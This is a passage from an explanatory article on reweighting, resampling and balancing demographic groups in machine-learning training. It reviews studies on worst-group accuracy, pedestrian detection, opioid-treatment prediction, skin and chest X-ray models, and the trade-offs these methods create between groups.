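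Weighting doesn't change these counts, but discarding samples reverses which one is larger. If discarding left 150 samples in each of the four groups, a model relying on the attribute would have to memorize 300 of the 600, while a model relying on the label's features would have to memorize only about 95.

The problem arises only when the groups differ greatly in size and the model has a shortcut that is easy to learn. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, or removed the information about the attribute, larger models did better on the worst group. They also proved that large models can have a worst-group error of at least two-thirds where a small weighted model would have an error of less than a quarter. The proof assumes that the majority is at least 2,000 times as large as the minority.

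### Fine-tuning with balanced classes

Earlier work had mostly trained small models from scratch or refitted only the final layer. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned pretrained models. They measured worst-group accuracy but balanced classes rather than groups.

LaBonte and colleagues compared loss weights (upweighting), balanced sampling (upsampling) and discarding data (subsetting). Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text benchmarks, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a race or religion. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the groups depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation. MultiNLI's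 classes are already equal in size, so they did not rebalance it.

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training with either upweighting or upsampling, and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfit the smallest group in the smaller class. In CelebA, each blond man counts 5.7 times as much as a person who isn't blond, and a model may memorize these 1,387 men instead of learning to recognize other blond men.

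The models were trained until they fit the data almost perfectly, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. Well-timed early stopping seems to reduce the damage, and Idrissi and colleagues had earlier achieved good results with upsampling after extensive tuning.

Subsetting helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds because it removes examples only from the larger class. Blond people are the smaller class in CelebA, so subsetting keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water are a small group within the larger class, so cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds reduces this group from 184 to about 56.

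LaBonte and colleagues therefore proposed a mixture of subsetting and upsampling. A developer first discards examples from the larger class until the classes reach a ratio such as 3:1, and then draws the classes equally often from what remains. This keeps more of the larger class than subsetting does and repeats the smaller class less than upsampling does.

The mixture was the best method on Waterbirds (81.1% worst-group accuracy at a ratio of 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6% at 3:1), but subsetting remained better on CelebA (74.1%). On each dataset, choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as using worst-group accuracy.

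In these experiments, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with a suitable class-balancing method, by up to 12 points among models that fit all the training data. With an unsuitable method or no balancing, larger models did no better or did worse. Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger weighted networks do worse therefore does not hold for all pretrained models.

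### Fine-tuning with balanced groups

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, ran a similar comparison using groups instead of classes. They fine-tuned BERT and the image model ResNet-50 on the same four benchmarks. Their groups are also combinations of label and attribute, so this is joint balancing.

| Dataset | Size of largest group relative to smallest | Balanced classes (LaBonte and colleagues) | Balanced groups (Hill and colleagues) |
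|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62 | Subsetting hurts | Mild decline with upweighting |
| CelebA | 52 | Upsampling and upweighting collapse | Upsampling and upweighting collapse |
| MultiNLI | 44 | Classes already equal | Upweighting collapses |
| CivilComments | 12 | Upsampling and upweighting collapse | Upsampling and upweighting collapse |

Group subsetting did not collapse on any of the four datasets. It also worked well on Waterbirds, where class subsetting had failed, because it keeps every member of the smallest group and reduces the other groups to the same size.

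The size ratios don't predict which datasets collapse. Waterbirds has the most extreme ratio but declines only mildly, while CivilComments has the least extreme and collapses under both methods. Weighting can also fail when a model doesn't fit every training example. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, BERT never fit all of MultiNLI at any size, yet upweighting its groups still led to a collapse, which the maximum-margin theory alone can't explain. Hill and colleagues suggest that the weights overemphasized noisy signals from the small groups.

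None of these experiments tested equal weight for demographic groups regardless of label. That weighting would make each man in CelebA count only 1.4 times as much as each woman, whereas joint balancing makes each blond man count 52 times as much as each woman who isn't blond. Equal group weight would therefore carry less risk of overfitting to blond men, but it would also do little to increase their influence on training.

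Hill and colleagues mainly studied last-layer retraining, which can add balance after ordinary training. The developer fits a new last layer to a smaller dataset not used in the original training. This is quick and requires group labels only for that dataset. It relies on the network having already learned useful features for the small groups, even if the original last layer gave those features too little influence.

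Earlier studies had reported gains even when the second dataset was as unbalanced as the first. Hill and colleagues considered whether the new layer was benefiting from a tendency to move toward the maximum-margin solution. They found that the layer was still far from that solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and that a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

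Balance was a better explanation. The experiments varied the minority groups' size in each dataset from 5% to 100% of the majority groups' size, with the total amount of data fixed. Retraining gave significant gains only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first. When it was less balanced, retraining lowered the worst-performing group's accuracy.

On CelebA, balancing the second dataset by group subsetting before retraining consistently gave higher worst-group accuracy than group upsampling or upweighting. The second dataset was half of the validation set, which has only 182 blond men, so subsetting would leave fewer than 400 images. That was enough because the rest of the network stayed fixed. Retraining had little effect on average accuracy.

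Equal group sizes did not always give the highest accuracy for the worst-performing group. On MultiNLI, this accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite other research in which the best mix for that dataset over-represents the majority groups.

When a pretrained model is fine-tuned, the same group weights can help at one epoch and have no effect or do harm at a later one, so developers can test them by tracking each group's accuracy on held-out data throughout training. If the worst group's accuracy starts to fall, they can stop there, or train the network without group weights and then retrain the last layer on a group-balanced subset. The evidence comes from models with about 110 million parameters or fewer, far smaller than current language models, and it doesn't establish whether or how soon those larger models would show the same collapse.

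## What happened to each group in studies of real people's data

The benchmarks in the last section mostly define groups by combining a label with an attribute. Fewer studies weight groups defined by demographics alone, and very few of those both use equal group weight and report results for each group. A study of pedestrian detection comes closest to doing both. Others use different weights or report only an average and a gap, which can hide a large drop in performance for one group.

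### A detector that improved for both groups

Wilson and colleagues trained a neural network to find pedestrians in photos taken from cars. Paid online workers sorted the pedestrians in the training photos by skin tone, using the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale. Types 1 to 3 were grouped as lighter-skinned and types 4 to 6 as darker-skinned. Skin tone is hard to judge in a small image, so the groups include only people who appear fairly large in the photos. The test photos had 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians.

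The measure was average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the people in an image and reports fewer who aren't there. The strict version counts a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least 75% of the total area they cover. The standard version averages the scores at ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%.

The team multiplied the loss on darker-skinned pedestrians by a factor of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 and trained the detector ten times at each setting. The table gives the average results.

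| Factor for darker-skinned pedestrians | Lighter-skinned, standard (%) | Darker-skinned, standard (%) | Lighter-skinned, strict (%) | Darker-skinned, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 60.8 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 56.4 | 53.9 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| 10 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.1 | 56.3 |

Giving the two groups equal weight would mean multiplying the loss for darker-skinned people by 3.45, the ratio of lighter-skinned to darker-skinned people in the training photos. Wilson and colleagues did not test that value, but their results at 3 and 5 are similar. At both settings, each group did better than with no extra weight, but the gap between them barely narrowed because the lighter-skinned group improved almost as much as the darker-skinned group. On the strict measure, the gap fell from 6.3 points to 5.1 at a factor of 3 and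 5.7 at a factor of 5.

The paper gives two conflicting formulas for the scheme. The one in the main text divides each group's total loss by the group's size, so a factor of 1 would already give the groups equal weight. But the one in the appendix doesn't divide by group size, and the paper calls a factor of 1 the standard unweighted loss, so 3.45 is probably right.

Neither skin-tone group did worse, which is consistent with the earlier proof for two groups. The proof shows that extra weight on one group cannot lower the training loss of everyone else combined. Here "everyone else" included lighter-skinned pedestrians, other objects, the background and all the people whose skin tone the workers could not judge. Large, clearly visible pedestrians have a lot in common whatever their skin tone, so extra weight on some of them could help the detector find the others. Detection may have become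 worse for small or distant pedestrians. A car needs to detect them too, but Wilson and colleagues give no results for them at the higher factors.

Short training is another possible explanation. Each run had only 3,350 training steps of eight photos each, and a larger loss on people may only have made the detector learn to find them sooner.

The test set is also small. Wilson and colleagues calculate that sampling error alone could shift a single detector's score by up to 17 points for darker-skinned pedestrians and 8 for lighter-skinned ones. Confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. Comparisons between factors are more reliable than this suggests because every detector was tested on the same pedestrians. The original gap is less certain. When the team tested eight detectors trained on a different dataset on the larger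 set of training photos, average precision was slightly higher for darker-skinned pedestrians (57.6% versus 56.2%). It was higher for lighter-skinned pedestrians once the team excluded people who were partly hidden.

### Equal weight for groups that are already similar in size

In the clearest test of the exact formula, Han and colleagues gave each group equal weight on the biographies described earlier, from which a model predicts a person's profession. Accuracy stayed at 82.3%. The gap in true positive rates between women and men, combined over all professions, fell from 16.0 points to 15.6, which is within the variation between training runs.

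The weights were too close to 1 to have much effect. The larger gender had only about 54% of the data, so weighting the groups equally gives each person a weight of about 0.93 or 1.08. It also leaves the mix of professions within each gender unchanged. If most of the nurses in the data are women and most of the surgeons are men, a model can still use gender as a clue to the profession.

In a second dataset, Han and colleagues trained a model to tell happy tweets from sad ones. The data had two groups of equal size: tweets that resemble African American English and tweets that resemble Standard American English. Because the groups were the same size, equal group weight gave every tweet a weight of 1, which is the same as ordinary training. Ordinary training left a gap of 31 points in true positive rates between the groups, because 80% of the training tweets in the first group were happy and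 only 20% in the second. Joint balancing cut the gap to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%.

We can't tell from these figures how either group fared. In the biographies, for example, joint balancing reduced the gap from 16.0 points to 7.4, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 74.7%. Both genders may have lost about 7.6 points of accuracy, or one may have lost nothing and the other between 14 and 17 points. The published results are consistent with either case and everything in between.

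Equal group weight left overall accuracy unchanged. The genders are close in size, so any gain in accuracy for one must have come with a similar loss for the other, apart from rounding. We can't tell which gender gained, if either did.

Different ways of pursuing the same balance can also give different results. Han and colleagues tried two ways to balance the genders within each profession. When they weighted the biographies, accuracy was 75.7% and the gap was 13.9 points. When they discarded biographies instead, accuracy was higher, at 79.4%, and the gap was smaller, at 9.7 points, even though the model trained on only 37,000 biographies.

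### False alarms in opioid treatment

In a much larger medical study, errors clearly moved from one group to another. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used US records of 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment with medication for opioid addiction. One task was to predict at admission whether a patient would drop out early. A clinic could use the prediction to decide who gets reminders, counseling or closer follow-up. White patients accounted for 309,011 episodes, with a dropout rate of 53%, and Black patients for 57,814, with a rate of 60%.

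The study used Kamiran–Calders reweighing. Wang and colleagues' formula leaves Black patients with 16% of the total weight, the same as before, although the paper describes the method as increasing the weight of groups with little data. The published counts give weights of 0.90 for Black patients who dropped out and 1.15 for those who did not. For White patients, the weights are 1.02 and 0.98.

For each of the four models, Wang and colleagues report the gap between the groups' false positive rates and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one. The table uses these two figures to calculate both rates. With logistic regression before reweighing, the gap was 29.67 points and the ratio 0.5444, so the higher rate was 29.67 / (1 − 0.5444), or about 65%, and the lower one about 35%. The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over ten runs. After reweighing, the calculation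 no longer shows which group has the higher rate, so the table gives a range that covers both groups.

| Model | White patients before | Black patients before | Both groups after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 35% | 65% | 41–42% |
| Random forest | 28% | 54% | 32–36% |
| Gradient boosting | 30% | 57% | 34–37% |
| Neural network | 28% | 57% | 37–41% |

Before reweighing, gradient boosting, which ranked patients best, wrongly flagged about 57 of every 100 Black patients who would have stayed in treatment. After reweighing, it wrongly flagged 34 to 37. For White patients, the number rose from 30 to between 34 and 37. White patients who stay in treatment outnumber Black ones by more than six to one, so the total number of false alarms rose. For each false alarm that reweighing removed among Black patients, it added between 1.2 and 1.9 among White patients.

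Whether Black patients benefited overall depends on what happens to patients who are flagged. The original model also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who would drop out, about 79% compared with 56% for White patients. Reweighing made these true positive rates nearly equal. White patients' false positive rate rose by only a few points, so their true positive rate is very unlikely to have risen by more than 20. The true positive rate for Black patients therefore very likely fell. If flagged patients receive extra help, some Black patients who needed it would no longer get it. Ionescu and colleagues' simulation predicts this loss for a minority with the higher base rate.

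By the earlier formula, weights between 0.90 and 1.15 lower the log-odds for Black patients by 0.25 and raise them for White patients by 0.05. These small shifts could move a rate by 20 points because many predictions probably lie close to the cutoff. The models were poor at distinguishing patients with the outcome from those without it, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69.

Wang and colleagues did not test equal group weight, which would have changed the weights much more, to 3.17 for each Black patient and 0.59 for each White patient. It would probably have changed these rates less, though, because race was one of the models' inputs and, as explained earlier, a group's total weight then has no effect on a logistic regression's average prediction for that group.

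Reweighing had mixed results for age. Patients aged 55 and over, about a tenth of the total, were more likely than younger patients to stay in treatment beyond 180 days (50% versus 37%). The models exaggerated this difference, and their false positive rate was 33 to 46 percentage points higher for the older group. Reweighing cut this gap to between 2 and 4 points. But in predicting dropout, where the age gap was small to begin with, reweighing widened it for two of the four models, including gradient boosting, where it grew from 5.3 to 7.5 points.

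### When a smaller gap helps nobody

In the opioid study, at least one group had fewer false alarms after reweighing. Wang and colleagues also tried setting a separate cutoff for each group after training, which brought some of the gaps below one point. They report that it often did so by making both the false positive rates and the true positive rates worse for every group in the comparison. This is levelling down, and it left even the group that the method was meant to help worse off.

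*Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several fairness methods for diagnosing skin disease, using two collections of photos. One method, FairAdaBN, adjusts part of the network according to the patient's group. Compared with ordinary training, it narrowed the gap between groups on all three of the paper's measures, but it also lowered both groups' F1 scores. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are right) with the true positive rate. On one collection, the score fell from 0.490 to 0.469 for dark skin and from 0.449 to 0.435 for light skin.

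The same thing happened on the other collection, and on both collections with a different type of network. A second method, FairQuantize, which stores some of the network's parameters less precisely, also narrowed the gap and lowered both groups' scores in all four comparisons. Some of the drops are under one point and each figure averages only three runs, but the direction was the same every time.

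The objection to levelling down is that patients gain nothing from equality achieved only by making other patients' diagnoses worse. *What is Fair?* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a study of more than 4,000 emergency patients with symptoms of a heart attack. Several symptoms predicted a heart attack in white men, but none did in white women. A model built on these data might be very accurate for white men and no better than chance for white women. If a rule demands equal accuracy and nobody has better data on white women, the only way to satisfy it is to make the model guess for white men too.

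Levelling down can happen even when the model could do better for both groups. Balashankar and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data and a classifier that has a single adjustable cutoff:

| Choice of cutoff | Accuracy for group a | Accuracy for group b | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with equal accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Compromise | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| Best for a | 83% | 55% | 69% |
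| Best for b | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Both groups do better under the compromise than under equality, although it opens a gap of 8 points between them. Balashankar and colleagues argue for judging a model by how far each group falls short of its own best accuracy. Under equality, group a falls short by 1 − 60/83, or 28%, and group b by 22%. Under the compromise, the shortfalls are 14% and 18%. The researchers look for models that cannot be improved for every group at once, and among those they prefer models with similar shortfalls across groups.

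This objection mostly does not apply to equal group weight, which does not require equal results. A developer who gave the groups equal weight and counted errors would pick the last row, because it has the highest average. Compared with the equal solution, group b would gain 17 points and group a would gain 3, leaving a gap of 14 points. If the loss is minimized exactly, the earlier proof rules out levelling down on the training data, but noise from the weights can still cause it on new data.

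### Should group size matter?

The more serious objection to equal group weight is that it improves results for the minority by worsening them for the majority. In the first worked example, Model B scores better under equal group weight, even though it makes 12 more errors in total than Model A. A hospital that could use either model would need a reason to accept the extra misdiagnoses.

One answer is that a developer who changes the weights is not taking away something the majority was owed. Wilson and colleagues call the usual loss function's emphasis on the larger group a design choice, and the majority's 5% error rate under Model A came from training in which a group's influence depended on its size.

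The pedestrian photos come from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the ratio of 3.5 to 1 reflects where the cars drove and whose skin tone the workers could judge. The ratio would have been different if the cars had driven through other neighborhoods, and it is hard to see why the choice of neighborhoods should affect how well a car detects anyone. When group sizes are an accident of data collection, ignoring them seems reasonable, and the complaint about extra errors is much weaker.

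The argument is weaker when the data match the population. Then the 12 extra errors are real, and someone who thinks each person's diagnosis matters equally has a good reason to prefer Model A. A defender of equal group weight can reply that a minority patient should not face a 25% chance of error when a majority patient faces 5%. This is the strongest argument for equal group weight, but the method ignores error rates and favors the smaller group even if that group is already better off.

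Fitzpatrick-17k is a collection of 16,577 skin photos covering 114 conditions, and substantially more of them show light skin than dark. Even so, the ordinary model scored 0.449 on light skin and 0.490 on dark. Equal group weight would therefore shift emphasis toward the group that already had the higher score. The case for ignoring group size is most convincing when the model serves the smaller group worse and that group's share of the data is a poor guide to its share of the people the model will serve.

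### Training for each group separately

Xu and colleagues reject the trade. They argue that even small losses of accuracy are unacceptable in medicine, and that a loss for one group rarely causes the gain for another. Once a developer has a better model for the underserved group, they can keep using the old one for the other group. In the worked example, using Model A for the majority and Model B for the minority would give 45 + 10 = 55 total errors, compared with 70 for A alone and 82 for B alone.

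The difficulty is training a good model for a group with little data. Training only on the group's own images barely helped in their experiments. Their method, SPARE, trains one model per group on everyone's images but gives each image its own weight:

w = e^(−d), where d = α × d_c + (1 − α) × d_g

The first distance, d_c, measures how much an image would have to change before the model's diagnosis changed. A small value means the image is a borderline case, from which the model can learn more. The second, d_g, measures how much the image would have to change before a separate classifier assigned it to the target group. It is zero for images that the classifier already assigns to that group. With α at its usual value of 0.5, borderline images that resemble the target group count the most.

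The table gives F1 scores for Fitzpatrick-17k and ISIC 2019. ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 images in eight categories, and Xu and colleagues split it by age. In the row for fixed weights, all images from the same group have the same weight.

| Training | Dark skin | Light skin | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.490 | 0.449 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| Separate models, own group's images only | 0.492 | 0.453 | 0.749 | 0.762 |
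| Separate models, fixed weight per group | 0.495 | 0.457 | 0.762 | 0.772 |
| Separate models, SPARE | 0.517 | 0.488 | 0.780 | 0.796 |

SPARE raised every group's score by 2.7 to 3.9 points. Separate training accounts for only part of this, since fixed weights gave much smaller gains, especially on the skin-tone data. The comparison didn't include a shared model trained with weights for individual images, so some of the benefit might be available without training the groups separately.

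The two models may not need to be fully separate either. When they shared about the first half of their layers, the score for dark skin stayed at 0.517 and the other scores fell by about one point. Sharing layers reduces the resources needed for each additional group, which would otherwise need its own full model.

An earlier study, *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022), tested the same idea by predicting whether breast cancer patients would die within five years. Of the 199,000 patients in the training data, 81% were white and about 13% died. To build a model for Asian patients only, the team multiplied the weight of Asian patients who died by a number from 1 to 20 and left every other weight at 1. They trained a model for each number and chose one using held-out data.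 The weights were not chosen to give each group the same total weight, and they change the balance between deaths and survivals within the group.

The share of deaths the model caught among Asian patients rose from 62% to 80%. A model built the same way for patients aged 40 to 49 raised their share from 58% to 76%. By contrast, giving deaths and survivals equal total weight across all patients barely changed the results for these groups. This is probably because the team recalibrated every model and chose a new cutoff after training, which would cancel a shift that affects all patients alike but not one that affects a single group.

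If so, much of the gain resembles the effect of lowering the cutoff for the chosen group, which also produces more false alarms. Survivors outnumber deaths by about seven to one in these data. If 13% of a group die, raising the share of deaths caught by 18 percentage points catches about 2 more deaths per 100 patients. A fall of only 5 points in the share of survivors that the model classifies correctly would add about 4 false alarms per 100 patients. Doctors might well accept that exchange, but the share of deaths caught does not show how many false alarms were added.

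Afrose and colleagues also tested models on groups they were not built for. These models used duplicated records instead of weights, which gave similar results.

| Model | Deaths caught among Asian patients |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62% |
| Built for Asian patients | 78% |
| Built for Black patients | 55% |
| Built for Hispanic patients | 58% |

So a model built for one small group can be worse for another than the original model. This also happened with age, where models built for patients under 30 and over 90 predicted fewer of the deaths among those aged 40 to 49 than the original did. The pattern was weaker for deaths in hospital, where the model built for Black patients was also the best for Hispanic and Asian patients.

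Using separate models requires a way to decide which one each person gets. Xu and colleagues propose a classifier that predicts the group from the image, but they score each group using its own model, so their results do not include the effect of assigning someone to the wrong model. Wang and colleagues object to the sorting itself because racial and ethnic categories are neither clear-cut nor mutually exclusive, and because a model for each could encourage the false belief that differences in outcomes are biological. A patient with one Black and one White parent would have to be assigned to one model or the other, and in the opioid data that choice could change whether the clinic calls the patient.

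## Why more weight on a group may not help it

A developer who wants a model to work better for a small group can give the group's existing samples more weight, or replace some of the other groups' samples with new ones from the small group. Both methods raise the group's share of the training loss, but only new samples add information about the group. In the 900/100 example, replacing 400 majority members with 400 new minority members would give the same shares as equal group weight, but with 500 people in each group.

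Large weights also add sampling noise, and their effect can weaken in large neural networks, so replacing samples should usually work at least as well as weighting them. If a group gains nothing from new samples in experiments that replace them, it is therefore unlikely to gain from extra weight on the samples it already has.

On five datasets, Rolf and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, varied each group's share from 0% to 100%, and trained models with and without weights that restored chosen target shares. For the Adult income data, the target was half women and half men, so this tested equal group weight. The weights had little effect on the random forest trained on these data. They also had little effect in predicting who would earn a certificate in an online course, and they increased the error in predicting book ratings. On two image datasets, drawing the groups at their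 target shares helped mainly when one group was almost absent from the data, and it helped less than a better mix of training images did.

### How much a group's own data matters

To describe when a different mix of data pays off, Rolf and colleagues model a group's expected error as:

error_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The σ part shrinks only when the group's own number of samples, n_g, grows. The τ part shrinks as the total number of samples, n, grows, whichever group they come from. The remaining error, δ_g, stays the same however much data the developer collects. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the σ and τ parts shrink. If p is 1/2, for example, a group needs four times as many samples to halve the σ part.

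If the developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' samples don't help and τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ is zero and one person's data are as useful as another's. Many cases lie in between, such as the earlier regression, where two groups differ only by a constant. There, a model with a group indicator needs a group's own samples to estimate that group's constant, but everyone's samples help estimate the effects of the features.

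A high error rate therefore doesn't show whether more data would help. Suppose two groups each have 100 samples and an error rate of 20%, with p = 1/2 and τ = 0. In one group, 15 percentage points of the error come from the σ part, so collecting 400 samples instead of 100 lowers the error to 12.5%. In the other, only 2 points come from the σ part, so the same increase in samples lowers the error only to 19%.

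The formula also gives the best mix for a fixed total. Let γ_g be the importance of group g's error, such as the group's share of the population. One more sample from the group lowers the importance-weighted error by about γ_g × p × σ_g² / n_g^(p+1). At the best mix this gain is the same for every group, because otherwise the developer could swap a sample from a group with a small gain for one from a group with a large gain. Each group's share should therefore be proportional to:

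(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

The table applies this to a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with p equal to 1.

| Minority's σ² relative to the majority's | Best share for the average error per person | Best share for the average of the two group errors |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 10% | 25% |
| Equal | 25% | 50% |
| Nine times | 50% | 75% |

Even a developer who cares only about the average error per person should often over-represent the minority, because a group's early samples reduce its error more than later ones do. A developer who cares about both groups equally should collect the same number of samples from each only if the groups have the same σ.

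The values that Rolf and colleagues fitted differ greatly between datasets. In a task with pictures of animals and vehicles, the fitted values imply that raising the number of animal pictures from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the error on animals from about 14% to 5%. In the Adult data, the same increase in the number of women cuts women's error by about 0.02 percentage points if the total stays fixed.

Developers can't easily estimate these values in advance. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and used each sample to recommend a mix for a new dataset of 40,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. On average, though, the recommended mixes gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal shares did.

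The formula also assumes that extra samples never do harm, but sometimes they do. Rolf and colleagues trained models on skin photos from several studies, one of which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. When they left that study out, the AUC on the other studies' images rose from 0.890 to 0.905. The omitted study contained only benign lesions, so a model could have learned to treat its style of photo as a sign that a lesion was harmless.

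### Changing a group's share at a fixed size

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, studied 21 ways of splitting data into two subgroups. They started from networks trained on a random part of each dataset. For each split, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, in which one subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They ran each setting nine times, using three starting networks and three random samples of the data.

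The four datasets were colored handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), photos of skin lesions (HAM10000) and online comments (CivilComments). The team fitted a straight line to each subgroup's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. On the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so a subgroup's balanced accuracy rose by 0 to 14 percentage points when its share of the fine-tuning data went from none to all.

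The table gives the change for some of the splits, averaged over the two subgroups.

| Dataset | Split | Change when fine-tuning the whole network (points) | Change when refitting the last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | White or non-White | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| | Front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| | Random | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
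| | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| | Source of the photo | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Random | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments | Mentions gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| | Mentions race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Random | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The random splits show how much the figures vary by chance, so changes of a point or less probably mean little. By that standard, the share of women had a real effect on the skin models but none on the X-ray models. Even for the skin models, a straight-line fit implies that raising a sex's share from 10% to 50% adds only about 2 points. The starting networks had also already been trained on both subgroups, which probably made the fine-tuning mix matter less.

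Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for which subgroups benefit from a larger share: the subgroup was rare in the starting data, the starting network was inaccurate for it, or it had an uneven mix of labels. None held in all three real-world datasets, and rarity had no statistically significant correlation with the benefit in any of them. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than a quarter of the X-ray data, yet their loss did not fall as their share rose.

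The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. In the comments data, subgroups with lower initial accuracy gained much more from a larger share (a correlation of 0.93), and the benefit correlated about as strongly with class imbalance. Initial accuracy also correlated moderately with the benefit in the X-ray data (0.52). Neither factor predicted the benefit in the skin data, but that dataset had only ten subgroups.

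### Distance between groups inside the network

Before its last layer, a neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers called a representation. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group needs its own training data only to the extent that the network represents its members differently from other people with the same label. They call this the latent separation hypothesis.

They measure the difference with total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

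In the digit experiment, the network had to tell even digits from odd ones, so it had to recognize the digit but could ignore its color. The distance between digits below 5 and the rest was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when fine-tuning left them out, while accuracy on red or green digits barely changed when those were left out. These subgroups all had the same size, label mix and initial accuracy, so none of the three common explanations could account for the difference.

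The team also proves a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Suppose that, for each label, the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε. The last layer makes its decision from the representation alone, so its accuracy on one group's positives can differ by at most ε from its accuracy on all positives. The same is true of negatives. Now compare two last layers trained with different group shares. Each one's accuracy for the group is within ε of its overall accuracy, so:

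change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

This reasoning works for balanced accuracy, or for groups with the same base rate. For ordinary accuracy, it can fail even when ε is zero. Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 90% and 10%. A model that always predicts positive and one that always predicts negative are each right for half of all people, but in the group with the higher base rate, the first is 90% accurate and the second 10%. Changing the groups' shares also changes the overall mix of labels in training, which can push predictions toward one label.

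The limit is also loose. The distance of 0.17 between low and high digits would allow a change of up to 34 points, and the smaller distance between colors would allow up to about 17. Because the limit is only an upper one, it doesn't show that well-separated groups will benefit from more data.

In experiments on all three real-world datasets, subgroups with more distinct representations gained more from a larger share. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 for whole networks that were fine-tuned or trained from scratch. Penalizing separation during the initial training cut the distance by about 13% and reduced the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00, a change too small to settle whether separation is the cause.

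A developer can measure separation without training dozens of models. Alloula and colleagues did this for two large pretrained X-ray models, and the distances correctly predicted that balancing by sex or race would do little. Balancing by scan type or viewing angle raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The team doesn't offer a way to calculate the best share. It also tested only two-way splits, so a finding that the share of non-White patients doesn't matter could hide an effect for one ethnic group within that category.

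### Women in medical images

The shadow of the breast can hide or imitate signs of lung disease on a chest X-ray, which makes the image harder to read for people as well as models (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*). Radiologists are familiar with this explanation for worse results on women's X-rays.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this with two public X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert. They trained models on data with no women, half women or only women, using one image per patient. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the NIH models did better on men whatever the share of women in the training data, even when it was all women, while the pattern was reversed for CheXpert.

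A physical difference between the sexes should have produced the same pattern in both collections. Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, which removed the breasts, and the gap remained. They then trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever collection the models had trained on.

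This last result suggests that at least part of the gap comes from the NIH test images or their labels, which software extracted from medical reports and which seem to contain many errors. Neither weights nor new training data can remove a gap with either cause. The share of women did matter for some diseases, so representation was part of the explanation but not all of it.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024), Čevora, Glocker and Bai found cases where women's results improved when the training data contained no women. Their models outlined organs in CT scans, and the team scored them by how well the outlines overlapped with the correct ones. In the AMOS dataset, the score for women's left kidneys was 1.25% higher after training only on men than after training only on women. The reverse did not hold for men, whose left kidney score in a second dataset,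 TotalSegmentator, fell from 0.96 to 0.90 when the team trained only on women.

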